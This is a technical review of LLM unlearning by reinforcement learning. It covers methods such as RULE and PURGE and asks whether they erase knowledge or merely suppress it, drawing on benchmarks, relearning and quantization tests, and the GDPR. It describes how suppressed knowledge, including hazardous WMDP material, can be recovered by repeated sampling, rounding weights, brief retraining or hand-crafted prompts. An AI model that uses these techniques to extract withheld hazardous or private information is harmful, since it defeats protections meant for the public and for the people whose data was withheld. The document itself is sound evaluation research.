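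Training can also weaken the model's preference for *Carrie* over *The Shining* before it reaches the best policy, even if the reward treats both titles alike. In a model with one adjustable score per answer, trained on the exact gradient of the average reward with no KL penalty, each step changes an answer's score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. At the start $\bar r$ is 0.1, so this product is −0.08 for *Carrie* and only −0.01 for *The Shining*. By the time harmless answers reach 45%, *Carrie* is about 3.7 times as likely as *The Shining*, and when they reach 99%, about 1.35 times. A KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio to eight, but with a weak penalty and a short run, training could stop long before that.

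*RL's Razor* includes a theorem that reinforcement learning without a penalty still ends at the successful policy closest to the original. The theorem doesn't fill this gap because it assumes that each step fits the rewarded samples almost completely and requires a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation.

The derivation also treats each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answer to one question without affecting any other. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on a plain question about King might also make the model less likely to answer *Carrie* when given a sentence with a blank, and the formula doesn't predict whether it will.

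PURGE also differs from the formula because it makes the current model the new reference at the start of each outer round. If every round reached its best policy, two rounds with β at 0.5 would multiply the weight of the harmless answers by $e^4$ in total and raise their share to about 86%, and three rounds would raise it to about 98%. The reset weakens the penalty, but *Carrie* remains eight times as likely as *The Shining*. Balbastre and colleagues keep the reference fixed, as does *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), which uses GRPO to make models forget well-known algorithms.

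This argument doesn't apply to methods with a different objective. For example, KARU's flattening term rewards a more even distribution where the fact would appear, so it can reduce the ratio even at the optimum.

### Measurements on unlearned models

The studies of accidental forgetting trained models to gain skills rather than lose facts, so they don't show what happens to knowledge that training is meant to remove. The closest measurement is TOFU's truth ratio. Zaradoukas and colleagues found that PURGE moved this score only slightly towards a retrained model's, and much less than NPO did. This is consistent with PURGE leaving the model's preference for the truth largely intact, but the run may also have been too mild to change much.

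RULE's result on TOFU suggests the opposite, since its truth ratios did not differ significantly from the retrained model's. But that test covered only two invented authors and 40 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

The CUSE experiments on images of people also give direct evidence that fresh samples don't always protect the target knowledge. Training on the model's own answers lowered accuracy about the people to be forgotten far more than training on a fixed set of answers did. But CUSE uses a teacher's grade for every token, so the formula for a single reward per answer doesn't apply to it. The model may also have learned only to avoid the correct option.

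## Is the knowledge gone or only unspoken?

If the KL argument is right, a model can learn to avoid naming King's first novel and still prefer *Carrie* to other titles whenever it does name one. Low scores on ordinary questions don't show whether that preference remains, so researchers use tests that examine more than the model's usual answer. A model that has lost the knowledge should respond to these tests differently from one that has learned to refuse.

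| Test | Erased model | Refusing model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times | Is right about as often as a guess would be | Mostly refuses, but beats a guess when it does answer |
| Measure the loss on passages about the target | Predicts them as poorly as a model that never read about the target | Predicts them about as well as before |
| Read the internal activations | They hold no more about the answer than those of a model that never learned it | They may still hold the answer |
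| Round the weights to lower precision | Nothing comes back | The answer may come back if rounding cancels the changes that cause the refusal |
| Retrain briefly on some of the forgotten facts | The other facts stay unknown | The other facts come back too |

In every row, the best comparison is a model that never learned the target. If that model also produces the answer, the answer came from a lucky guess or from the test itself. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because knowledge can survive in a form that the test misses.

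### PURGE's loss on passages about the target

Among the reinforcement learning methods, PURGE has the most direct evidence of this kind. It comes from RWKU's membership-inference test, which measures the model's loss on passages about the target and on other passages. Unlearning should raise the loss on the target passages without changing it on the others.

| Phi-3-Mini | Loss on target passages | Loss on other passages |
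|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.04 | 38.66 |
| Instruction only | 43.59 | 45.10 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.25 | 38.73 |
| Supervised refusal training | 40.02 | 38.64 |
| NPO | 44.75 | 39.50 |
| PURGE | 40.26 | 38.64 |

PURGE raised the loss on target passages by only 0.22, compared with 4.71 for NPO. Its final loss matched that of a gradient ascent run that had hardly changed the model. Zaradoukas and colleagues still read PURGE's row as evidence of effective unlearning, but the right-hand column shows only that PURGE left the other passages alone.

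The benchmark reports these figures as sums over the targets. If they cover the 20 people whose training runs the paper plots, the average loss per token rose from about 2.00 to 2.01, so a typical token in these passages became about 1% less likely, compared with about 21% with NPO. The change would be modest even if it were concentrated in a few important words. If one token in ten carried a fact and the entire rise fell on those tokens, each would become only about 10% less likely, and a title with a probability of 80% would drop to about 72%.

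We would expect this if PURGE suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. PURGE rewards only answers to questions, so a model can get the reward by avoiding certain words when someone asks about King, without changing how it predicts an encyclopedia article about him. A model that had lost the knowledge would assign lower probability to the names and titles in that article.

The follow-up study of graded rewards is consistent with this reading. The loss on target passages is again between 40.2 and 40.3 for all three main rewards, even though those models scored lower on questions about the target than the first PURGE models did. (Zaradoukas and colleagues report the loss with the sign reversed.) PURGE also changed TOFU's truth ratio only slightly, which supports the same reading.

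A high loss isn't proof of forgetting either. The instruction-only model has its original weights, yet its loss rose by 3.55 on target passages and even more on other passages, so the instruction made it worse at predicting text in general. NPO raises the loss mostly on target passages, which looks more like forgetting, but RWKU has no retrained model to show how high the loss should go. Deeb and Roger (2024) add in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, not whether the model knows a particular fact. A model could fail to recognise one article about King and still have learned about *Carrie* from another.

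### What RULE and KARU leave in place

Xu and colleagues, who developed KARU, compared next-token probabilities before and after unlearning with RULE and found that the change was concentrated on the first token of each fact. The model became less likely to begin a name, but once the name had begun, the model completed it much as before. At points where a fact was due, RULE also raised the entropy by 0.405, about a sixth of the gap that Xu and colleagues measured between real and invented facts.

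A model that never learned a name might also complete it correctly from a strong hint, since "King" is an easy guess after "Stephen". But if the model still predicts the later tokens of a less obvious name correctly, that suggests it still knows the rest of the fact.

No outside group seems to have published a repeated-sampling, activation, low-precision or relearning test of models trained with RULE, PURGE or KARU. Zaradoukas and colleagues have released their PURGE models, so other researchers could run all four tests on them. In the closest outside study, Balbastre and colleagues trained new models with PURGE's word lists but checked only each model's most likely answer. The evidence from here on comes mainly from models that unlearned by other methods, so it bears on reinforcement learning only indirectly.

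### Repeated sampling

Benchmarks usually score the answer that a model finds most likely. An answer with a probability of 1% doesn't appear in such a test, but someone who asks the question often enough will probably see it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, define leakage over $k$ tries as the expected score of the most revealing answer:

$$\mathrm{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

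In their main test, $S_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ implies the correct one and 0 otherwise. They sample 200 answers to each question, count the number $c$ that leak, and estimate the leakage as

$$1-\binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the 200 include at least one leak. If two of the 200 leak, the estimate is 1% for a single answer and 87% for 128 answers.

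The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's invented authors, averaged over the questions. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| TOFU | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Method proposed in *Leak@k* | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
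| Retrained model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The increase in correct answers with more tries doesn't prove this, because it also occurs in the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors but gets 62.2% of the questions right at least once in 128 tries. Some of the facts must be easy to guess. For example, one question from the MUSE news articles is which bus route will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. A model retrained without the article gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries.

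Comparing NPO with the retrained model is more informative. NPO moves the model 69% of the way from the original to the retrained model when measured on a single answer, and 53% when measured on 128 answers. So repeated sampling reveals knowledge that one answer misses, but less than the rise from 20.6% to 74.5% suggests.

The paper's method is also called RULE but is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' method. In each round, it samples answers from the current model and adds the leaking answers to the forget set, much as on-policy training penalises leaks that appear in the rollouts. Its low leakage suggests that methods such as PURGE, which also train on sampled answers, might leak less than NPO under repeated questions. This is untested, and any benefit might not extend beyond the types of question used in training.

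A leakage of 4.1% isn't evidence of erasure, however. A model that never learned about these authors would guess the right answers far more often, so this one has learned either to avoid those answers or not to guess.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that once a sampled answer contains the first token of the forgotten fact, the model becomes much more confident about the tokens that follow. That matches what KARU's developers saw and explains how a rare first token can lead to a complete leak. When Reisizadeh and colleagues limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 20% of the probability, leakage hardly rose with the number of tries. A company that runs a model on its own servers can set such a limit, but it can't impose one on people who have downloaded the weights.

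### Probes and patching

Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from a model's activations, but the probe can learn to answer by itself. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, includes three safeguards against this. It tests each probe on people who were not in the probe's training data, compares it with a probe trained on random labels, and repeats the test on a model trained only on the retain set. If the probe does just as well on that last model, it hasn't detected any knowledge of the target.

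A failed probe is weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disturbs the activations in some of a model's layers when a prompt concerns hazardous subjects. Probes do poorly on RMU models, yet people have extracted hazardous information from them with carefully worded prompts. A probe reads only what the model computes for a given prompt, and the weights may hold more. The same problem could affect a test of ASRU, whose warm start pushes activations towards those for unfamiliar people. A probe might find nothing there only because training had targeted the activations it reads.

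Activation patching requires no trained classifier. The tester copies internal values from one run of a model into another and observes how the output changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) evaluates 150 unlearned models this way and compares the result with other measures of forgetting, 20 in all. It also checks whether each measure's result stays the same after rounding and after brief relearning, because a score that changes easily under either is poor evidence of erasure.

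### Rounding the weights

Developers often round a model's weights to 4 or 8 bits each to save memory, which can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and unlearning changes each weight by 0.0001. A weight will round to the same value as before unless it was close to the boundary between two rounded values. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, only about one in a hundred will round to a different value.

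*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures this survival rate directly, as the share of edited weights whose rounded value is different after unlearning. In its tests on Llama 3.2 1B, edits concentrated in selected layers survived more often than edits spread over the whole network.

That makes rounding an obvious test for RULE and PURGE, since reinforcement learning usually makes small changes to many weights. If the model could recall *Carrie* again after rounding, that would prove the knowledge had survived. But RULE's warm start uses supervised training, which tends to make larger changes, so its refusals might remain even if rounding erased some of the later changes.

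A method can pass the precision test without erasing any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so they still contain everything they did before. The method lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks from 43.1% to 26.5%, about the level of guessing. On TOFU, its combined scores at 4 and 8 bits agreed to within 0.01 in five of six settings.

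Rounding can also damage a model instead of restoring its knowledge. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models trained to forget MUSE's news articles with gradient ascent or NPO, without protection for the retain set, lost most of their usefulness when rounded to 4 bits. The paper's own method looks for weights that keep scores on the forgotten material low even when rounding shifts them slightly. It needed to perturb only about 0.1% of the weights.

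### Relearning one fact by training on another

Deeb and Roger start from a stricter definition of removal than any benchmark score. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone when

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0.$$

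The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year was correct, because unlearning would have produced the same range of possible weights even if the organisation had been founded in 1949.

By this definition, an answer with an unusually low probability reveals the fact just as one with an unusually high probability does. PURGE's word list contains the answers to avoid, so if King's first novel had been a different book, training would have made that book's title less likely instead. A model that names any novel except *Carrie* therefore still contains information about *Carrie*.

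Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They have the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining doesn't teach the model the remaining facts, since knowing when one event happened doesn't help it work out when another did. If accuracy on the remaining fifth returns, the model must still have had those facts, and the retraining must have removed a general tendency to withhold answers.

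The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from its original training: the years of major 20th-century events, general knowledge from the MMLU benchmark, and hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark. Each test set had 157 questions and each retraining set had 628. Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a model that had only learned to avoid a particular format would be easy to detect.

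They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that reduced accuracy on the material to keep by at most 5%. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the untouched facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three kinds of knowledge. That is far above the rate for a model that only guesses, which would still be well above zero because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

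Retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy to 25% on knowledge the model was meant to keep. The same happened with RepNoise, a method designed to resist retraining, after the researchers had tried a wide range of settings.

These experiments did not include RULE. Its refusals would probably be at least as easy to reverse, since its reward doesn't target the facts. The closest evidence on refusal itself is earlier work, cited by Deeb and Roger, in which a little fine-tuning weakened the refusals that chatbots learn in safety training. But that work concerned harmful requests in general, while RULE's refusals are tied to one person's name, so it is unclear whether retraining on some King questions would restore answers to others.

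### Does relearning teach the facts again?

The main objection to relearning tests is that they can put knowledge back into a model that had lost it. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, NPO reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26%, close to guessing. Three passes of retraining on material from the forget set raised it to 51%, and in another test 60 retraining samples raised it to 63%. Sixty samples can hardly teach a whole subject, so much of the knowledge had probably survived. But retraining on the forget set could also have taught the model some of that knowledge again, and without the same test on a model that had never learned the subject, nobody can say how much.

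Other evidence also suggests that NPO's 26% came from avoidance. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the same kind of questions, their NPO version of Zephyr chose it more than 90% of the time. It wrote gibberish when asked open-ended questions.

Deeb and Roger address the objection by retraining on one set of facts and testing on another, so the retraining set doesn't contain the answers. To check that it doesn't reveal them indirectly, they also invented random names and birth years and ran the retraining on a model that had never seen any of them. The model's best accuracy was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and some of the difference comes from reporting the best of many runs.

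They also ran the opposite check, on a model they knew still held the facts. They taught it the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. Then they froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and was 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining quickly brought the first group back to 83%. So, at least for birthdays, the test detects hidden knowledge and shows almost none when the knowledge is gone.

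Another control is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the target, as *Open-MMUnlearning* does with its retain-only model. If both models improve at the same rate, the retraining is teaching them the facts from scratch. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. This control works even when the forgotten facts depend on each other, as facts about one author usually do. Because it needs a model that never learned the target, it would work for TOFU's invented authors but not for King.

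Retraining on material without the target facts avoids the objection. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearned hazardous biology from Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained the model on 282 documents of either general biology or unrelated encyclopedia text. With the paper's proposed method, the probability of the correct answers recovered by at most 0.1 points, and rounding the weights raised it by no more than that. This is one of the better results for any unlearning method. But the test is easier to pass than Deeb and Roger's, and in the paper's own comparison, retraining on material closer to the target was always at least as effective at recovering the answers.

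Even in the stricter test, failing to recover the knowledge doesn't guarantee that it was removed. If each hidden fact were stored in a different place, training the model to state some of them might not help it state the rest.

### Facts from fine-tuning are easier to remove

Deeb and Roger's main experiment gave a very different result for the invented birthdays. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give about 30%, so almost none of the knowledge had come back. Only RMU had a high recovery rate.

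The model had learned these birthdays in a short fine-tuning stage, not in its original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind.

If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it is. RULE's good match with a retrained model on TOFU may therefore be weak evidence that it could remove Llama's knowledge of Stephen King, who appeared in many places in its original training data.

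### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

Distilling the unlearned model into a new network is one way to move from suppression closer to erasure. The new network starts with random weights and learns to imitate the old one's outputs, so it can't inherit facts that stay hidden in the old weights. *LEAF-OPD* and the other distillation methods for unlearning don't have this advantage because their student network starts with the original model's weights.

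The new network (the student) can still learn anything revealed in the outputs it imitates from the old one (the teacher). PURGE's models predict passages about their targets almost as well as the original model does. A student that copied those predictions word by word would learn about King, even if the teacher never used his name when answering questions. The same would happen with RULE wherever its model still completes a sentence with *Carrie*. Distillation can therefore remove more than the first round of unlearning did, but only if the teacher also leaves the facts out of ordinary prose or the training text doesn't include the target.

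It also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a new network, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. No one seems to have published such an experiment with a model unlearned by reinforcement learning, so the size of the benefit for RULE or PURGE is unknown.

### When hiding the knowledge may be enough

Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing information from a model. If the information is hard enough to get out, it may not matter that the weights still contain it. On this view, a relearning test is too strict for a refusing model that runs on a company's own servers, where users can ask questions but can't retrain the model. Repeated sampling and adversarial questions would be the right tests in that case.

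Testers can't easily tell when the information is hard enough to reach, because they can try only some of the possible prompts. Deeb and Roger point to RMU, which withstood many automated attacks before people found working prompts by hand. If the facts were gone, no prompt could bring them back, but a model that hides them has to be tested against each new type of prompt.

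## Which purposes call for refusal and which for erasure?

The reason someone wants knowledge gone determines whether it matters that the model still holds it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) separate two aims that research on unlearning often conflates: removing the effect of particular training data from a model, and keeping particular content out of its answers. They argue that achieving either one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a model may still contain a phone number it withholds, and it may still produce the number after being retrained without it, because it has learned from other data what phone numbers look like.

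Even a model that meets the retraining standard can reveal information about the target. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has no data about a person but infers their health from data on similar people and a few details in the prompt.

### Deleting a person's data

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). These include when the organisation no longer needs the data, and when the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis applies, according to Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, a Spanish government page that reproduces the article. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the exceptions,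 which include freedom of expression and information.

Under that exception, a request from Stephen King to delete the title of his first novel would probably fail, because the title is a fact about his public work. A private person whose address or illness ended up in the training data has a stronger case for deletion, but RWKU tests only knowledge about famous people.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, states in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in an AI model's parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain them, deliberately or not, by asking it questions. Regulators should consider all the means people are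 reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download may need tougher tests than one that only employees can reach.

Training a model to refuse mainly helps make personal data harder to obtain through questions. The EDPB likewise says that measures acting on outputs may do this without making direct extraction any harder. It adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. PURGE's models would have trouble meeting the condition on direct extraction, because they still predict passages about their targets almost as well as before.

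A model can be lawful even if it isn't anonymous. If a regulator finds an infringement, it can choose a proportionate remedy, from a fine to deletion of the whole model, and can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. The opinion lists "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the extra safeguards that may help a developer justify using the data, but it doesn't say they satisfy a request under Article 17.

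A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is a precedent for accepting suppression. As Bogen and colleagues recount, the court ruled that Google should remove certain links from the search results it shows in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Google's measures had to prevent people from reaching the links by searching for the name of the person concerned, or at least seriously discourage them.

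A proposed change to the GDPR would write a similar fallback into law for sensitive data, such as health records. According to the text reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (2026), a developer who finds such data in a model despite precautions must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must instead protect the data from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to others. The European Commission, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives having to re-engineer the model as an example of disproportionate effort. The proposal prefers erasure but would accept effective suppression. It was still under negotiation in early 2026, and *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides, reports that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor had asked for clarity on the exemption's scope.

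### When a refusal gives the request away

A refusal can keep someone's address private and still reveal that the model treats that person differently. Zhang and colleagues, who developed RULE, warn that unnatural replies can reveal that unlearning has taken place and help attackers work out what the model is hiding. They present RULE's fluent refusals as a remedy, but a fluent refusal can be just as revealing. An outsider could ask the same question about the person and about twenty invented names. If the model declines in a distinctive way only for the real person, the outsider learns that this person was the target.

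RULE rewards the model for naming the target, but this doesn't necessarily reveal the unlearning, since "I'm not familiar with" followed by a name is also a natural reply about a stranger. To hide the unlearning, the model needs to answer questions about the target as it answers questions about people it has never encountered. This is feasible for a private person, whom most models don't know, but much harder for King, because a claim never to have heard of him would stand out.

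PURGE's wrong answers would attract less attention, but they create a different privacy problem. The EDPB notes that personal data obtained from a model can be inaccurate, and Bogen and colleagues note that a false inference about someone's health may still violate their privacy. So replacing a person's real illness with an invented one is a poor way to honour a deletion request.

Some requests concern the model's training rather than its replies. Bogen and colleagues suggest that output suppression may not be a relevant remedy when a person objects that a company trained on their data without consent. Retraining without the data might be enough for such a request, even if the new model could still guess some of the facts.

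### Copying a book and knowing its plot

US copyright protects an author's expression, but not the facts and ideas in the work. To avoid infringing outputs, a developer has to stop the model from reproducing passages of *Carrie*, but doesn't have to remove the fact that the heroine has telekinetic powers. Preventing exact copies isn't enough, because a text can also infringe if its expression is substantially similar to the original. Bogen and colleagues stress that there is no formula for deciding when it is. A short summary is much safer than a scene-by-scene retelling that follows the author's wording closely.

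The MUSE benchmark measures word-for-word recall and knowledge of the story separately, and RULE reduced both almost to zero on the Harry Potter novels. For copyright, only the reduction in word-for-word recall is clearly useful. Losing knowledge of the story means the model declines questions about the plot that it could lawfully answer, including those from people writing criticism or parody.

PURGE's reward is an even worse fit for copyright. It gives 0 to an answer that contains the title *Carrie*, which is a fact, and 1 to a page copied from the novel if the page contains no listed name. DeMem rewards paraphrase, which is closer to what copyright requires. The facts survive, but that does little harm here. Refusal is sensible when someone asks the model to recite a chapter, so a suitable reward could penalise long copied passages without penalising answers to ordinary questions about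 the book.

Taking the book out of the training data wouldn't guarantee success either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because he appears in people's personal photographs. Similarly, a language model could learn parts of a novel from long quotations in reviews.

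Erasure would matter more if a court ruled that the model itself was an infringing copy, because US law lets courts order infringing material destroyed. When Bogen and colleagues wrote, courts had rejected claims that models are derivative works.

### Dangerous knowledge on a server and in a download

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for whether a model could help with weapons and cyberattacks. *ICCU* (2026) reports that WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Nobody seems to have published WMDP results for a model trained with RULE's, PURGE's or KARU's rewards. Those methods have mostly been tested on questions about people, novels and news.

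Their success there may not carry over to dangerous knowledge. RULE makes its boundary questions by swapping one person's name for another, but a question about a dangerous virus has no such simple counterpart. If a harmless virus is swapped in, the answer might still describe a laboratory technique that works for both. PURGE's list would have a similar problem, because dangerous and ordinary chemistry share most of their vocabulary.

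Results from other methods show that a WMDP score can easily be misleading. The table gives figures from *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026). Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

| Method | WMDP biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.0% | 26.9% |
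| NPO | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| RMU | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| The paper's own method | 27.3% | 56.5% |

The first three methods look successful on WMDP only because the models can no longer answer anything. After training on the cybersecurity material, the gradient ascent and RMU models had identical scores on WMDP and on MMLU, which suggests that both always chose the same letter. The older methods ran with default settings and might have done less damage with better tuning.

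A score of 25% isn't even the right goal. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions harmless, including one on how to change a file's permissions. The model in that study originally got 58% of the questions right. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

$$\frac{108\times0.25+20\times0.58}{128}\approx0.30.$$

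A lower score would mean that the model had lost or was withholding harmless knowledge too.

The standard for success depends on who controls the model. If the developer runs it on its own servers, the aim is to keep users from getting dangerous help by asking. Refusals and filters on questions and answers can help with this, and the developer can respond when someone gets around them. The developer can't enforce any of these controls once anyone can download the weights, so a downloadable model should also pass a relearning test.

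Making a model resist retraining can reduce its general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compared four methods, all tuned to score close to 25% on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Three models scored between 53.5% and 54.2% on general knowledge, while the one trained with Relearning-resilient scored 41.4%. The methods differ in several ways, so its resistance may not explain the whole gap. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that adding terms to NPO's training objective prevented the recovery that occurred with plain NPO, at least when attackers retrained the model on the forgotten biology material.

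Even complete erasure would leave some risks. A user can paste a document into the prompt and ask the model to explain it. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs help with a single reaction that is harmless by itself. They also note that people can work out toxic formulas from high-school chemistry, which no developer would want to remove.

### The case for refusal and the case for erasure

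Refusal would have advantages even if erasure were easy. Users who get an open refusal know that the model is withholding something and can look elsewhere, whereas a model that has lost a fact may produce a false one. Refusal is also predictable, and a developer can check it by asking a list of questions and counting the refusals. But the refusal has to be worded honestly, as in "I can't discuss this person".

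A developer can also reverse a refusal if a court overturns the order that required it, or if the model has confused the target with someone of the same name. This is easiest when the refusal comes from a filter or a separate set of added weights, as in LoRA. If training has changed the main weights, the developer needs a saved copy of the original model, which still contains all the information the target wanted removed.

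Keeping the knowledge can help a system withhold it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him. Likewise, a model that declines questions about King has to know that he wrote *The Stand* to decline a question that identifies him only as the book's author.

A model trained to refuse must still recognise the protected information, so it can leak it through a prompt nobody tested, or after someone steals its weights or another company trains it further. Erased knowledge can't leak in any of these ways, and the developer doesn't need to maintain a list of protected people. Erasure is also the only way to satisfy someone who objects to a company holding their data at all. However, nobody can yet confirm that knowledge has been erased from a large model, and a mistake is hard to undo.

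Bogen and colleagues think that people who ask for unlearning often care mainly about what the model outputs. They advise regulators to expect reasonable best efforts, not perfect results, from both removal and suppression. In their survey, Xu and colleagues extend the distinction beyond the model, since search indexes, caches and an assistant's stored memories can also bring the information back. Even after unlearning information about a person, a model could still look that person up and repeat what it finds.

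### Forgetting many people

RULE's two training stages take about half an hour per person on four A100 processors, so a thousand requests handled one after another would take about three weeks on the same hardware. Zaradoukas and colleagues report that their whole PURGE experiment took about 350 hours on one H200 processor. Both methods use far less compute than retraining a large model.

These figures don't cover the harder problem of making one model forget many people. The RWKU experiments with RULE and PURGE start from the original model each time and produce a separate copy for each person. A company needs a single model because it can't run a different one for everyone who has asked for deletion. Zaradoukas and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

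Results for other methods suggest that repeated unlearning requests are difficult to handle. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) lists scores for seven existing methods on the six MUSE criteria, using the news articles. All seven scored lowest on how well a model holds up after repeated requests, though scores on different criteria aren't strictly comparable. *ICCU* avoids retraining by putting refusal rules in the model's context. Zaradoukas and colleagues object that such methods use up limited prompt space and may leak what they are meant to hide.

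RULE also has difficulty with a long series of requests. When the target is King, its boundary set trains the model to keep answering questions about people like J.K. Rowling. If Rowling then asks to be forgotten, the developer has to train the model out of answers that were rewarded in the previous round. The developer must also keep King out of every later boundary set, or the model will learn to talk about him again.
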